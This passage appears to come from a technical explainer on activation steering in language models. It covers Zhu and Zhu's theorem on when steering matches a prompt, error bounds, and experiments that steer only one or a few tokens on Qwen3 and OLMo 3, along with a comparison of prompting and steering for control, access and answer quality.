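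The condition is easy to meet in a single head. If activations have 4,096 numbers and values have 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the score. But a layer has many heads, and all of them receive the same shift. The values of 32 such heads may together depend on all 4,096 dimensions, in which case every shift changes at least one head's value. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads in which a suitable shift exists for each head but no single shift works for both. The errors of different heads sometimes cancel when the layer combines their outputs, so a match for the whole layer is possible but not guaranteed.

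The proof also holds the query and the activations of the other tokens fixed. In a real run, a prompt token changes the activations that enter the next layer, and steering changes them differently unless it matches the prompt's effect in every head. The queries and keys then differ between the two runs, so the theorem no longer applies. Zhu and Zhu don't prove that finding a new shift at each layer would make the whole model behave identically. The equations also leave out normalisation and the effect of token positions.

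Even in one head, the shift was designed for one query. If the query in the example doubles, every exponential is squared, and the output with the prompt token falls to $(4\cdot1+36\cdot5)/104=1.77$, while the output with the shifted token stays at 2. If the query grows by only 10%, the two outputs differ by less than 0.02.

The match survives any change in the query that is perpendicular to two vectors, $\Delta k=W_K(h_p-h_t)$ and $W_Kr$. With queries of 128 numbers, that leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can vary freely. If $\rho$ is the size of the part of the change that lies outside this safe set, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two of the original values, the error is at most

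$$\min\left\{D,\;\frac{D\,\big(2\lVert\Delta k\rVert+\lVert W_Kr\rVert\big)}{4\sqrt m}\,\rho\right\}.$$

The bound grows in proportion to $\rho$ until it reaches $D$. It can be very loose. For the doubled query, the bound is about 4.5, while the actual error is 0.23.

With a longer prompt or more steered positions, the change must be perpendicular to more vectors, so the safe set shrinks. Zhu and Zhu found the same pattern in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose attention includes the parts missing from the equations. The error was very small within the safe set, grew with distance from it, and tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens.

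### Stopping after one or a few tokens

A prompt stays at the start of the text but affects everything that follows, so Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering could also stop early. They started steering at the last token of the prompt and stopped after one or five positions. They call this Prefix Steering, but it is unrelated to the learned vectors of prefix-tuning. They used difference-in-means vectors because the shift in their theorem depends on the particular prompt and text. In OLMo 3 7B, shifts calculated for the theorem pointed partly in the same direction as these vectors, but that doesn't make the vectors a solution to the equations.

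Zhu and Zhu tested two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 14 billion weights, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, replying with positive sentiment, replying politely, ending the solution of a mathematics problem with the answer in a box, and ending it with the answer in plain text. They measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, for the first three tasks, and by accuracy on the mathematics problems for the last two.

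The study also used two steering methods. One adds a vector to the model's activation, and the other, COAST, rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length. The study used 50 separate examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal accuracy.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and it usually preserved more general ability. Zhu and Zhu report the control and ability scores in plots, without exact values. On OLMo 3 7B, steering only the last prompt token generally preserved the most ability, while steering five tokens gave more control with some loss of ability. Steering every token gave the strongest control in several cases. Gradually reducing the steering strength, or adjusting it at each step, did not consistently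 improve both control and ability.

Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering gave more control than prompting over refusals and plain-text answers. The models tend to box mathematical answers even without being asked, and Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompts are weaker when they go against such a tendency, as the instruction to use plain text does.

The experiments comparing short and continuous steering tested added vectors only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of an activation. If continuous steering works best at 0.3, for example, they would have missed it.

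A stronger steering vector can partly make up for steering fewer positions. If an attention head gives the first of two steered positions a quarter of their combined attention and the second three quarters, steering only the first requires a vector four times as strong to add the same amount to the head's output. This calculation is exact only if the attention weights don't change, but in OLMo 3 7B the strength it gave had the smallest average error of the strengths tested.

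It is unclear how steering a single token can affect the format of an answer that comes after a long chain of reasoning. Steering might change the first words of the reasoning, which then lead to the format, just as the rest of a refusal may follow from an opening "Sorry". But the steered token also keeps its changed keys and values in all the later layers, and every new token can attend to them, much as it would attend to an instruction. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Blocking attention to the steered position after the first few words, as Sia and colleagues did with translation prompts, could do so.

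### Access, general ability and precision

Anyone who can send text to a model, including through a commercial service, can prompt it. Steering requires reading and changing the model's activations while it runs, so it is normally limited to people who have the weights. The methods also differ in how much preparation they need for each new behaviour.

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation in the experiments above |
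|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | text only | one instruction |
| Activation addition | read and change activations | two prompts, plus a search for layer and strength |
| Difference in means, as used by Zhu and Zhu for sentiment and politeness | read and change activations | 200 example sentences and 50 examples for choosing the settings |
| Steering trained to copy a prompt, for personality traits | activations and gradients | up to 1,000 prompted responses that show the trait |

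Once the steering vector has been computed, using it takes up no positions in the context. Prompts can also lower the quality of answers. In the formatting experiments, Phi-3-mini's coherence score was 92.4 without an instruction, 84.6 with a prompt and 89.1 with adjusted steering in one layer. However, the prompt produced the right format more often.

Steering gives finer control over degree than prompting does. Changing $\alpha$ can make a reply slightly or very polite, though too high a value makes the reply less relevant. A prompt is better for exact details because it can specify three sections, a certain language or a particular name without new training. Combining the two worked best for formatting. With a prompt and adjusted steering in one layer, the four models followed between 83.2% and 93.1% of instructions, compared with between 61.8% and 85.7% with the prompt alone. Mistral-7B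 improved the most, from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.
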